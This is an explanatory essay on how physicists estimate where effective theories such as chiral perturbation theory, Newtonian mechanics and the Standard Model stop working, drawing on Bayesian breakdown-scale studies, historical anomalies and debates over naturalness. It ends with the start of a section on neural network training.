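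X = X_ref × (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …)

X_ref is the rough size of X. Physicists often take it from the simplest calculation, which makes c₀ equal to one. Q is the momentum or mass typical of the process, divided by the breakdown scale. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on are pure numbers.

The method assumes that these coefficients are all roughly the same size, usually around one. This is a form of **naturalness**, the assumption that the pure numbers in a theory are not very large or very small without a reason. Physicists have also applied naturalness to the mass of the Higgs boson, with much less success. Melendez and colleagues say they have no general proof of the method's assumption and try to check it in each case.

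Suppose the first three corrections to some prediction are 20%, 4% and 0.8%. Each is a fifth of the one before, so Q is probably near 0.2. If the process has a momentum of 100 MeV, the breakdown scale is near 500 MeV. The table shows what other values of Q would imply. The last column gives the probability of these three corrections at each Q, relative to Q = 0.2, assuming the coefficients come from a bell curve with a typical size of one.

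| Q | c₁, c₂, c₃ | Breakdown scale | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 4, 8 | 1,000 MeV | practically 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 | 667 MeV | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 500 MeV | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 | 333 MeV | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 250 MeV | 0.06 |

Even with such a regular pattern, the scale could plausibly be 350 or 600 MeV, and real corrections are less regular. Physicists therefore use Bayesian statistics. They start with a wide range of possible breakdown scales, weight each one by how well it explains the corrections, and report the range that remains likely. They also let the typical size of the coefficients vary rather than fixing it at one.

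This method doesn't require a better theory or an experiment beyond the limit, but someone must have calculated several corrections that come in a known order. It doesn't work for Newton's laws, because they have no built-in list of corrections.

### One theory with two limits

The strong force, which holds nuclei together, is one example. The full theory describes quarks and gluons, but it is very hard to solve at low energies, so physicists often use an effective theory called chiral perturbation theory, whose particles are pions and nucleons (protons and neutrons). The pion is the lightest particle affected by the strong force, with a mass of about 139 MeV. For the quantities below, Q is the pion's mass divided by the breakdown scale. Physicists can change the pion's mass in computer simulations of quarks, and they often simulate pions heavier than real ones. They then use the effective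 theory to work out the result for real pions, so they need to know how heavy the pion can be before the theory fails.

*Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N* (Ekström, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) estimates the limit for a nucleon's mass and for its axial coupling, g_A, which helps determine how quickly a free neutron decays. It estimates the limit for the axial coupling twice, using different published values for the theory's constants.

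| Quantity | Breakdown scale | 68% range |
|---|---|---|
| Axial coupling, first set of constants | 251 MeV | 201–271 MeV |
| Axial coupling, second set | 211 MeV | 181–231 MeV |
| Nucleon mass | 491 MeV | 401–551 MeV |

Earlier work had put the limit for two nucleons scattering off each other at about 600 MeV.

For a simulated pion with a mass of 300 MeV, Q is about 0.6 for the nucleon's mass, so the corrections still shrink, but about 1.3 for the axial coupling, so they grow. In the second case, the theory can't be used to correct the simulation.

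At the real pion mass, the theory is also less accurate for the axial coupling than for the nucleon's mass. Both calculations stop at the fourth power of Q. If the next coefficient is about one, the first missing term is roughly 0.2% for the mass but 8% for the axial coupling, assuming the axial coupling's limit is 230 MeV. By this estimate, the theory is accurate to 1% for the mass but not for the axial coupling, even though the real pion mass is well below both limits. Ekström and colleagues point out that a theory stops being useful well before the breakdown scale, where every term is the same size.

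The limit is probably low because this version of the theory leaves out a particle called the Delta, an excited state of the nucleon that is about 290 MeV heavier. For pions without nucleons, the lightest particle left out is the rho meson, at 770 MeV, so physicists often assume a much higher limit there.

One large term shows how the Delta affects the estimate. In the series for the axial coupling, the term with the cube of the pion mass is about 31% of the main result, using the first set of constants and the real pion mass. If the breakdown scale were 770 MeV, Q³ would be 0.006, and the coefficient multiplying it would have to be about 52. If the scale is 251 MeV, Q³ is 0.17 and the coefficient is about 1.8. The assumption that coefficients are near one therefore favors the lower scale. Physicists had long attributed the size of this term to the Delta.

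The Delta affects some quantities much more than others. Two of the theory's constants account for most of the large term because their effects add up, giving about 14.7 in the units that Ekström and colleagues use. The same two constants appear when the weak force acts on a pair of nucleons, but there they mostly cancel and leave about 1.4. Two-nucleon scattering doesn't seem very sensitive to the Delta either. A theory that leaves out a particle can therefore fail for one quantity at energies where its predictions for another are barely affected.

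### A case where physicists already knew the limit

An even simpler theory of nuclei also leaves out pions, so nucleons interact only when they touch. Physicists therefore expect it to fail at momenta near the pion's mass, about 138 MeV, which makes it a good test of the statistical method.

*Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory* (Ekström and Platter, 2024) estimates the breakdown scale from predictions for neutrons scattering off protons. Ekström and Platter first allowed any scale from a fortieth of the pion's mass to forty times it. The corrections to the predictions narrowed the 68% range to between 0.96 and 1.69 pion masses, with a middle value of 1.4, or about 190 MeV. When they changed their assumption about the size of the coefficients, the middle value moved to one pion mass.

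They then repeated the exercise with neutrons scattering off deuterons, nuclei made of one proton and one neutron. In *The breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory in the three-nucleon sector* (2025), they report a limit of about 100 MeV. The 68% ranges from the two kinds of scattering do not overlap. Combining them gives 135 MeV, very close to the pion's mass, but Ekström and Platter say this comes from averaging one estimate above that mass with one below it. The separate results are a fairer test, and each is within a factor of about 1.4 of the expected scale. That is good for a method that began with a range of 1,600 to one, but the combined figure makes the method look much more precise than it is.

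### How much to trust these estimates

The stated errors on an estimated breakdown scale can be far too small. In *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2025) examined several versions of the theory of the force between two nucleons. The versions differ mainly in how they suppress the force at very short distances, where the calculation would otherwise fail. In one version, the estimated breakdown scale was 530 ± 40 MeV using the first two coefficients, 590 ± 30 MeV using three, and 810 ± 30 MeV using four. For five of the six versions they studied most closely, the first estimate was well outside the error bars of a later one. For a different family of versions, only two coefficients were available, and the estimates ranged from 700 to 1,300 MeV, which Millican and colleagues call implausibly large.

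When versions of a theory give different breakdown scales, physicists sometimes have to settle for an average. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) studies the reaction that begins the Sun's main chain of nuclear fusion. One version of the theory gave a breakdown scale near the rho meson's mass of 770 MeV and the others gave less than 500 MeV, so the paper used 550 MeV for all of them.

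Physicists can check the assumption about coefficients when enough of them are available. Melendez and colleagues used the early corrections to predict a range for the next one, then calculated that correction and counted how often it fell within the range. A 68% range should contain it about 68% of the time. The ranges did reasonably well for some versions of the theory. They failed for others because large and small coefficients alternated, which made the ranges too narrow at one step and too wide at the next. This check can catch an irregular pattern in the terms already calculated, but it can't rule out an unexpected value in a later term.

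Another problem is that the method finds the scale at which the coefficients look natural, which need not be the scale at which the corrections become equally large. Hassanzadeh, Hoferichter and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Naturalness scale inference in chiral perturbation theory and chiral logarithms*. They studied pions without nucleons and got scales from about 350 to 900 MeV, depending on the quantity.

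For the pion decay constant, which governs how fast charged pions decay, the two scales agree. At the real pion mass, the first correction is about 7% and the second about 0.1%. The method gives a limit of 908 MeV, and at that mass the corrections are 37% and 34%, so they barely shrink from one to the next.

For a number that describes how slow pions scatter off each other, the method gives a limit of 765 MeV with one set of constants. But for a pion of that mass, the first correction is 29% of the main result, and the second is nearly four times the main result. The second correction is so large because its three parts, each of a normal size, happen to have the same sign. The series therefore fails at a considerably lower mass than estimated, even though no single coefficient looks unusual.

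## What could physicists know when a theory gave no warning?

Newton's laws of motion, unlike Fermi's theory, don't indicate where they fail. Suppose someone films two billiard balls colliding at 3 metres per second and plays the film at a hundred million times normal speed. The balls seem to move at the speed of light, yet everything in the film still obeys Newton's laws. Someone who knows only those laws has no reason to think they fail at any particular speed.

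The same is true of action, a quantity with the units of energy multiplied by time. Quantum effects matter when the action of a process is close to Planck's constant, h, which is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. But Newton's laws give exactly the same paths if every mass and every force in a system shrinks by the same factor, so they contain no smallest action.

Physicists recover Newtonian mechanics from relativity by letting the speed of light grow without limit, which removes it from the equations. In *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, Rivadulla disputes the view of the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend that the result is not strictly Newton's theory.

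*The Dome* (Norton, 2008) shows that the equations of Newtonian mechanics allow a mass at rest on top of a dome of a certain shape to start moving spontaneously. This oddity within the theory doesn't suggest that the theory fails near the speed of light or inside a molecule. Physicists had to learn that from outside the theory, and they often started from an **anomaly**, a stable disagreement between a theory and measurement that the theory's users cannot explain.

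### Gases that warmed too easily

In the nineteenth century, physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, which they assumed obeyed Newton's laws. This theory accounted for the pressure of a gas very well, but it did much worse on specific heat, the heat needed to warm a fixed amount of a substance by one degree.

The problem came from the equipartition theorem. Molecules in a gas exchange energy when they collide, and according to the theorem, each independent way a molecule can hold energy gets the same average share, ½kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A nitrogen molecule, made of two atoms, has seven such ways. It can move in three directions and rotate about two axes. It can also vibrate along the line joining its atoms, which counts twice because the vibrating bond holds energy both in its motion and in its stretching.

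Physicists tested this with the ratio of a gas's two specific heats. A gas that is free to expand needs more heat per degree than one in a rigid container, because it also pushes its surroundings outwards. If each molecule has f shares of energy, the first specific heat divided by the second is 1 + 2/f.

| What the molecule can do | Shares | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 3 | 1.67 |
| Move and tumble about two axes | 5 | 1.40 |
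| Move and rotate about three axes | 6 | 1.33 |
| Move, tumble about two axes and vibrate | 7 | 1.29 |

The ratio of air's specific heats can be measured from the speed of sound. Newton's formula, which ignores the warming of air as sound compresses it, gives a speed of about 280 metres per second at 0°C. The true speed is 331. The square of 331/280 is the ratio of the specific heats, about 1.40. Air, which is nearly all nitrogen and oxygen, therefore behaves as if its molecules never vibrate.

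In *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies*, an 1875 lecture to chemists, Maxwell explained why this was so hard to fix. The measured ratio of 1.408 implied about 4.9 shares. If molecules were mere points, they would have only three. But heated gases give off light at sharp frequencies, and he took this as evidence that their molecules vibrate. A molecule that can change its shape has at least six shares, so the ratio could be at most 1.33, and any further complexity would lower it. He called this "the greatest difficulty yet encountered by the molecular theory".

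Physicists disagreed about which assumption to blame. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that molecules interact with the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Maxwell replied that this would only raise the calculated specific heat, which was already too high. Boltzmann later got a specific heat ratio of 1.40 by treating the molecule as rigid and counting only two rotations. He had counted the right number of motions, but Newton's laws gave no good reason for leaving out the vibration.

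*On Feynman's Discussion of Classical Physics Failing at Specific Heat* (Stacey, 2021) collects other reactions. James Jeans wrote in 1904 that the theory was in "flagrant opposition to experiment". He suggested that energy had not finished spreading among all the motions. The physicist Richard Feynman later taught that Maxwell's remark was the first discovery that the laws of classical physics were wrong. That is easier to see in hindsight, and Maxwell himself concluded only that something essential was missing from the theory of how molecules collide.

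### Kelvin denies the conclusion

In April 1900, Lord Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. The first was the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and the second was equipartition. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) shows that the lecture does not discuss the light given off by hot objects, though many people have since written that this was the second cloud. It also shows that the remark about physics being otherwise finished, which many people have taken as Kelvin's view, is misattributed.

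In the printed version of *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, Kelvin (1901) compared the ratio minus one with measurement. For a molecule of two atoms, equipartition allows at most 0.2857, but the measured value for air is about 0.406. Mercury vapour and helium, which are gases of single atoms, were also a problem. Their ratios are close to 1.67, as if their atoms can only move about, yet each gas gives off light at many frequencies. Kelvin thought the result for air was enough to disprove equipartition.

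He had never accepted the proof of the theorem either, so he looked for mechanical examples in which it fails. His secretary, William Anderson, worked out more than five thousand collisions by hand. In one example, an atom bounces around in a cage while other atoms fly in and strike it. Anderson picked the speeds of the incoming atoms by drawing numbered cards from shuffled packs. Across 300 collisions, the incoming atoms had on average 2.4 times the energy of the caged one, although equipartition requires the two averages to be equal.

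The error probably came from the cards, which gave fast and slow atoms in the proportions found in a gas. Fast atoms reach the cage more often than slow ones, but Kelvin allowed for this only when he added up the results, so the caged atom still met too many slow atoms.

Kelvin ended by proposing to "deny the conclusion". This is close to a Moorean argument, though he relied on measurements as well as on his sense that the theorem was improbable. He was right that real gases do not share energy equally. But he blamed the proof, when the error was in Newtonian mechanics, from which the theorem does follow under fairly general conditions. His confidence that the conclusion was false did not help him find the false premise.

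Lord Rayleigh, whom Kelvin quotes at length, came closer to the real difficulty. In most mechanics problems, physicists can treat a very stiff rod as rigid and ignore its vibrations. But under equipartition, the bond between two atoms gets its full share of energy however stiff it is, so classical physics gives no grounds for ignoring its vibrations.

### The ratio that needed Planck's constant

Later in 1900, Max Planck introduced the constant h to explain the light from hot objects. Einstein (1907), in *Planck's Theory of Radiation and the Theory of Specific Heat*, applied the idea to atoms vibrating in solids. He assumed that a vibration with frequency ν can hold only certain amounts of energy, 0, hν, 2hν and so on. Its average energy is then

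E = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

When hν is much smaller than kT, a vibration's average energy is almost exactly kT, the two shares of kT/2 that equipartition gives it. When hν is much larger than kT, collisions rarely supply enough energy for even the first step, so the vibration takes up almost no heat.

The same formula works for the vibration of a gas molecule. For nitrogen, hν/k is about 3,400 K, which physicists call its vibration temperature. At 300 K, hν/kT is therefore about 11, and only about one molecule in 80,000 is vibrating. Writing x for hν/kT, the vibration adds this fraction of its classical amount to the specific heat:

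x²eˣ / (eˣ − 1)²

| Temperature | hν/kT | Fraction of the classical amount | Ratio of specific heats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 11.3 | 0.15% | 1.40 |
| 600 K | 5.7 | 11% | 1.38 |
| 1,000 K | 3.4 | 41% | 1.34 |
| 2,000 K | 1.7 | 79% | 1.30 |
| 3,400 K | 1.0 | 92% | 1.29 |

This also solves Rayleigh's problem. A stiffer bond vibrates faster, so hν is larger and it takes a higher temperature to excite the vibration. Physicists could measure T and many frequencies before 1900. But classical physics has no constant that turns a frequency into an energy, so nobody could have calculated hν/kT or known that it mattered.

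Solids had shown a similar anomaly. In *On the Present State of the Problem of Specific Heats*, a report for a 1911 conference, Einstein (1914) cites an 1875 measurement of diamond's specific heat at −50°C. It was about 0.76 calories per degree for a standard number of atoms, while equipartition gives 5.94.

According to Klein (1965), in *Einstein, Specific Heats, and the Early Quantum Theory*, it was also well known before 1900 that carbon and other light elements approach the expected specific heat when they are hot enough. So even without a better theory, physicists could record the temperatures at which the old rule worked to a given tolerance for each substance they tested. They could not calculate those temperatures for an untested substance. Einstein's theory made at least rough estimates possible, because the light a solid absorbs can reveal the frequencies at which its atoms vibrate.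 Klein gives the resulting rule of thumb that a vibration adds almost nothing to the specific heat when hν/kT is above 10, and about the full classical amount when it is well below 1.

Some physicists were slow to accept even a successful explanation. In a letter to the 1911 conference, quoted by Montambaux, Rayleigh still found it paradoxical that a stiff bond should absorb no energy from a collision.

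### Mercury and the missing planet

Mercury travels around the Sun in an ellipse, and the ellipse slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of this turning. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a small part that it does not explain, later measured at about 43 arcseconds per century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and at that rate the ellipse would take about three million years to turn once.

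Le Verrier had good reason to suspect that a hidden planet was disturbing Mercury. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and he had calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. But nobody ever found a planet disturbing Mercury, as Symmetry's *How to break a theory* recounts.

In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. In Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. Hall found that raising the power from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's motion. But the same change would make the Moon's orbit turn by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, and later measurements of the Moon ruled that out.

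Uranus and Mercury both strayed from their predicted orbits, so astronomers knew that either the law of gravity was wrong or their list of bodies pulling on the planet was. The two discrepancies looked much alike. Uranus was being pulled by Neptune, which was not yet on the list, and Neptune's discovery made an unseen planet seem a more likely explanation for Mercury too, although there the law was wrong.

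The size of the anomaly also didn't show how far the failure extended. A hidden planet could have explained it even if Newton's law was exact everywhere, whereas Hall's change implied that the law was slightly wrong everywhere. Astronomers could still rely on the law where they had tested it. *Can good theories be falsified?* argues that, at worst, new data about more remote cases narrow the range in which a good theory is accurate. Mercury's orbit fitted that description, but astronomers couldn't work out the new range from it.

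Einstein's general theory of relativity did, in 1915. In this theory, the ellipse turns during each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury, this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

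The important ratio is GM/(c²a), about 0.000000026 for Mercury. Newton could have calculated GM/a, which is the square of a speed of about 48 kilometres per second. But his theory had no other speed to compare it with, just as classical physics had no energy to compare with kT. Once the formula included c, astronomers could calculate the effect for planets where nobody had noticed an anomaly. It is about 8.6 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.8 for Earth. They could also see that Newton's law would fail badly close to any object dense enough that the ratio is no longer small.

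## Have physicists expected a limit where none appeared?

Nothing in Newton's laws showed that they would fail, but particle physicists have also used their methods to predict limits and then found that the theory kept working beyond them. Those predictions relied on naturalness, the assumption that dimensionless numbers in a theory are not very large or very small without a reason. Physicists had some grounds for trusting naturalness because it had worked before.

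### The charm quark

By the early 1970s, experiments had given clear evidence of only three kinds of quark, the up, down and strange. The neutral kaon, a particle that contains a strange quark or its antiparticle, comes in two versions whose masses differ by about 7 parts in 10¹⁵.

This tiny difference limits the three-quark theory, as Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, explains. The calculated difference grows with the square of the breakdown scale Λ:

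(difference in mass) / (mass) = G_F² f² sin²θ Λ² / 6π²

G_F is the constant from Fermi's theory. The other two constants also come from experiments. The constant f is 0.114 GeV and describes how kaons decay, while sin θ is 0.22 and describes how readily the weak force turns a strange quark into an up quark.

With these values, the formula reproduces the measured difference when Λ is about 2.2 GeV. If the three-quark theory remained valid up to 100 GeV, the formula would give a difference about 2,000 times too large, and some other contribution would have to cancel nearly all of it. Naturalness rules out such a coincidence, so something new should appear by about 2 GeV. *Naturalness* (Craig, 2022) uses a slightly different formula and puts the limit at about 3 GeV.

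Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had already proposed a fourth quark, charm, which stops the growth. The charm quark's mass roughly takes the place of Λ. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this to estimate its mass at about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters discovered charm later in 1974, and its mass is about 1.2 GeV.

In *Probing New Physics*, Gaillard (2002) recalls that the low value worried them because nobody seemed to have seen such a particle. They "rounded it off" to 2 GeV until a reader of the draft insisted that they had really found 1.5 GeV. They then added a second calculation, which gave 2 GeV again.

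The close match was partly luck. *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns against taking the accuracy of the estimate too seriously. *KL→2μ, KL→2γ, and quark masses in gauge models* (1974) estimated the mass from two other kaon decays and got about 5 GeV. *Comment on calculations of the KL→μμ̄ decay rate in gauge theories* (1976) later concluded that one of those decays puts no useful limit on the mass. Gaillard and Lee also already knew from theory what sort of particle to look for. As with the W boson, this helped turn a rough limit into a mass.

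Most of the other successes are explanations after the fact. For example, charged pions are slightly heavier than neutral ones, and similar reasoning about this difference implies that a theory of pions alone fails at or below 850 MeV. The rho meson does appear at about 770 MeV, but physicists already knew about it when they made this argument.

### Why the Higgs boson seemed to need company

The Standard Model is the current theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Experimenters found the last of its particles, the Higgs boson, in 2012. Its mass is 125 GeV.

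In quantum theory, short-lived particles constantly appear and disappear in empty space. The Higgs boson interacts with them, which changes the square of its mass by

κΛ²

Here κ is a pure number of a few hundredths, which depends mostly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Giudice compares the effect to putting a slow particle into a hot gas, where collisions soon give it about as much energy as the gas particles have. Λ corresponds to the temperature, so one would expect the Higgs boson's mass to be not far below Λ.

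The electron doesn't have this problem. The correction to its mass is proportional to the mass itself and grows only with the logarithm of Λ. The correction would be less than a fifth of the electron's mass even if Λ were 10¹⁹ GeV, the Planck scale, where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become important.

The difference comes from symmetry. If the electron had no mass, the theory would have an extra symmetry that keeps all corrections to the mass at zero. In 1979, Gerard 't Hooft used this idea to define naturalness more exactly. Under his definition, a constant measured in units of Λ may be much smaller than one only if setting it to zero makes the theory more symmetrical. The Higgs boson's mass does not meet this condition in the Standard Model.

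In 2008, the data still allowed a Higgs mass of up to 182 GeV, and Giudice calculated that new physics should appear below 1.0 TeV (1,000 GeV). With the mass that experimenters later measured, his formula gives about 0.55 TeV. The table shows what happens if the Standard Model holds to higher energies.

| Breakdown scale Λ | Correction ÷ measured squared mass |
|---|---|
| 0.55 TeV | 1 |
| 1 TeV | 3.3 |
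| 10 TeV | 330 |
| 1,000 TeV | 3.3 million |
| 10¹⁶ TeV (Planck scale) | 3.3 × 10³² |

In the last row, other contributions would have to cancel the correction to about one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide.

The predicted limit depends on how much cancellation one accepts. Koberinski (2024), in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics*, gives a limit of about 1 TeV under strict assumptions and about 1,000 TeV under weaker ones. By the formula above, the 1,000 TeV limit allows a cancellation to one part in three million.

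### What the colliders found

The most popular way to avoid the cancellation was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' effects on the Higgs mass offset those of the known particles, but this helps only if the partners are not much heavier than about 1 TeV.

*The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) recounts that in 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice used naturalness to derive testable predictions. If supersymmetry needed no cancellation finer than one part in ten, an earlier collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, should have found supersymmetric partners, but it found none. By 2008, the versions of the theory not yet ruled out needed cancellations to within a few percent.

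The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN then raised the limits. *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (Giudice, 2017) reports that, in the simplest versions of supersymmetry, the LHC had ruled out partners of the gluon up to about 2 TeV and partners of the top quark up to about 1 TeV. Partners heavier than this would require a cancellation finer than one part in a hundred. Supporters could keep the theory by accepting more cancellation each time the limits rose, so no single result refuted it.

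Some physicists had doubted the prediction from the start. Giudice recalls a breakfast in 2003 at which Guido Altarelli, who led CERN's theory division, said the LHC would find nothing except the Higgs. Kenneth Wilson, who helped create the modern understanding of effective theories, had argued in 1970 that particles like the Higgs were unlikely at energies experimenters could reach. In 2004 he called that argument a "blunder" and said it made no sense.

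The journalist Gayoung Lee (2026) writes in *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade* that many people expected the LHC to find physics beyond the Standard Model, but it did not. The results CERN lists include the Higgs boson, more than 85 new particles made of quarks, and limits on where other new particles could be. The LHC shut down in June 2026 for the upgrade and should restart in 2030. Physicists on one of its experiments then expect to record about 180 million Higgs bosons, enough to search for much smaller deviations from the Standard Model.

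These results are strong evidence against the strict prediction of new particles near 1 TeV. They provide little evidence about the weaker limit of 1,000 TeV, which the LHC cannot reach.

Precise measurements at lower energies suggest an even higher limit. Like other effective theories, the Standard Model can include extra terms that shrink as the breakdown scale Λ grows. Experiments agree with the theory without those terms, which Koberinski says suggests that Λ is far above 1,000 TeV. That estimate also assumes that the pure numbers in the extra terms are near one. The same assumption made the estimated limit of the photon theory ten times too high, so weakly interacting new particles could still be much lighter than that. But the same framework has given two very different estimates of the limit, one from the Higgs mass and one from the lack of evidence for the extra terms.

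### The energy of empty space

Naturalness gives a much worse answer for the energy of empty space. According to general relativity, this energy should affect how the universe expands. Astronomers can account for the observed expansion with an energy density that corresponds to about 0.003 electronvolts (eV). Quantum corrections to the density grow as Λ⁴, so the estimate is too large by a factor of

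(Λ / 0.003 eV)⁴

This ratio is about 10⁵⁸ if Λ is 1 TeV and about 10¹²² if Λ is the Planck scale. Physicists call the mismatch the cosmological constant problem and often quote it as 60 to 120 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

If no large cancellation occurs in the vacuum energy, particle physics should fail at 0.003 eV, less than a hundredth of the energy of a particle of visible light. But the theory works at energies tens of trillions of times higher. Exact supersymmetry would have cancelled the vacuum energy, but it would also have given each known particle a partner of the same mass, which experimenters would have found long ago.

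The prediction is less clear than the size of the mismatch suggests. Koberinski and Smeenk (2022), in *Λ and the Limits of Effective Field Theory*, point out that particle experiments depend only on differences in energy, so the Standard Model gives no definite value for the energy of empty space. The conflict arises only when physicists assume that this energy is real, that it produces gravity as other energy does, and that an effective theory can include gravity.

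Koberinski and Smeenk reject the last assumption for the universe as a whole. To build an effective theory, physicists must separate high energies from low ones. They can do this when space is nearly static or nearly flat far away, but there may be no suitable way to do it in an expanding universe. If so, the naturalness estimate failed because physicists used effective theory outside its domain of validity.

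Another response is that we could only observe a small value. Giudice notes that galaxy formation is very sensitive to the energy of empty space. If there are many universes with different values, only those with small ones may contain observers. Robert Dicke used similar reasoning to explain why several pure numbers in physics are all close to 10⁴⁰. Paul Dirac had noticed the pattern and inferred that gravity weakens as the universe ages, but stronger gravity in the past would have made the Sun hot enough to boil the oceans. Dicke instead explained the numbers by the time stars need to make the carbon and oxygen that life requires. His explanation needed only one universe, though, and Koberinski and Smeenk call the version with many universes "an act of desperation".

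Craig still defends naturalness as a strategy for deciding where to look. He argues that people notice the unsolved problems and forget the many quantities that fit naturalness. His concern about selection bias is fair, but most of the successes he cites explain things physicists already knew. He also cites Bertrand Russell's example of failed induction, in which a farmer feeds a chicken every day until he wrings its neck.

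### Why the tested range is safer

Sean Carroll draws a much more confident conclusion from the same framework. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that an effective theory comes with a specification of where it applies. Nobody could tell from Newton's law of gravity whether it would fail for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. In an effective theory, the important quantity is the energy at which individual particles interact.

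Carroll sets the limit for known physics at 10¹¹ eV, or 100 GeV, because experimenters have thoroughly explored collisions up to that energy. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle. Even with nuclear reactions and a margin of safety, everyday life stays below about 10⁹ eV. *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) also notes that physicists have tested the equations of known physics under far more extreme conditions than chemistry, biology or engineering require.

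An unknown effect could still matter if its dimensionless coefficient were enormous. Suppose a correction grows with energy E as (E/Λ)², with Λ at 10¹¹ eV. At 10 eV, (E/Λ)² is 10⁻²⁰, so the correction would need a coefficient of 10¹⁸ to change a chemical energy by 1%. But the same correction would then overwhelm everything else in collisions near 10¹¹ eV, where experimenters see no such effect.

Experiments also limit how strongly unknown particles can affect ordinary matter. If a particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and create that particle, given enough energy. Physicists can check for such particles by measuring the lifetime of the Z boson, which is shorter the more kinds of light particle it can decay into. The measured lifetime implies 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and physicists already know of three. Carroll concludes that no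 unknown particle with less than half the Z's mass interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do, and neutrinos have almost no effect on everyday objects.

His argument requires that quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events don't influence each other all hold at least approximately. It also uses a form of naturalness, since he expects the pure numbers in the corrections to be near one. But the danger for everyday physics is a number far too large, unlike in the Higgs puzzle, where the number is far too small. High-energy collisions can rule out many such large numbers directly.

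Carroll's limit of 10¹¹ eV is therefore the energy up to which experiments have shown that the theory works, not a prediction that it fails there. Physicists know from the framework that energy is the quantity to check.

### Can the Standard Model mark its own limit?

Koberinski argues that the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space both lead to wrong predictions of where the current effective theory breaks down. He infers that its replacement is unlikely to be an effective theory of the same kind. He recommends that people building new theories abandon the effective-theory framework, while experimenters keep using it to organize their search for small deviations.

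The evidence for that inference is weak. Unlike the specific heat of gases or the orbit of Mercury, neither problem is a measurement that disagrees with theory, since physicists put the measured Higgs mass into the Standard Model. Koberinski himself says that new theories have usually needed such disagreements as a guide, and that the Standard Model has no major persistent ones.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has a more general worry. Physicists can show that many different high-energy theories look the same at low energies, but their proofs cover only theories within the framework, and the successor may not be one of them. *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* partly answers this by arguing that even a quite different final theory should very likely look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies, provided that it is a quantum theory and that relativity and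 the independence of distant events hold at those energies. This supports Carroll's confidence about everyday life, but it does not establish how low the energy must be.

Other people keep the framework and give up naturalness. The physicist Aneesh Manohar thinks the puzzle comes from giving too much importance to the constants in physicists' equations at very high energies. Those constants depend partly on how one does the calculation, whereas experiments measure the actual Higgs mass. The Higgs mass may still be far below the scale of new physics, but Manohar does not think this must be a problem. Joshua Rosaler and Robert Harlander also reject the special status of the high-energy constants. Rejecting it removes the conflict, but also the reason for expecting new physics at any particular energy.

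The philosopher Porter Williams thinks physicists cannot drop naturalness so easily. He takes it to express the idea that physics at low energies does not depend on the details at high energies, which is what makes effective theories possible. The Higgs mass seems to violate this. If the Standard Model held up to 1,000 TeV, changing the correction to the squared Higgs mass by one part in a million would shift the total by more than three times the measured value.

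Franklin (2018), in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, replies that independence from what high-energy particles happen to be doing is different from independence from the laws they obey. A different high-energy law might give a very different Higgs mass, but the laws don't change from one experiment to the next. Whatever those laws are, physicists can measure a limited number of constants at low energy and use them to predict other results. Franklin concludes that an effective theory can be reliable within its range even if it is unnatural. This seems right, and it explains why the Standard Model can pass so many tests yet be such a poor guide to its own limit.

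Some predictions of a limit are stronger than the one from the Higgs mass. Fermi's theory had to fail because it predicted probabilities greater than one. A Higgs mass far below the breakdown scale is only surprising, and how surprising depends on what one assumes about an unknown theory. Nuclear physicists can compare several corrections to their theory, but nobody has yet detected the corrections needed to do the same for the Standard Model.

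Physicists can therefore be much more confident that the Standard Model works at the energies they have tested than they can be about where it stops working. New physics could appear a little above the energies the LHC has explored, or only near the Planck scale, more than a trillion times higher. Chemists do not need to know where it appears, because they work at energies of a few electronvolts.

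## Does neural network training have ratios of this kind?

For everyday matter, physicists know to check energy. Researchers have found a few pure numbers that serve a similar purpose in neural network training.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer calculates the loss, a number that increases as the network's outputs on a set of examples get worse. The computer then works out which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest, moves the weights a step that way, and repeats.

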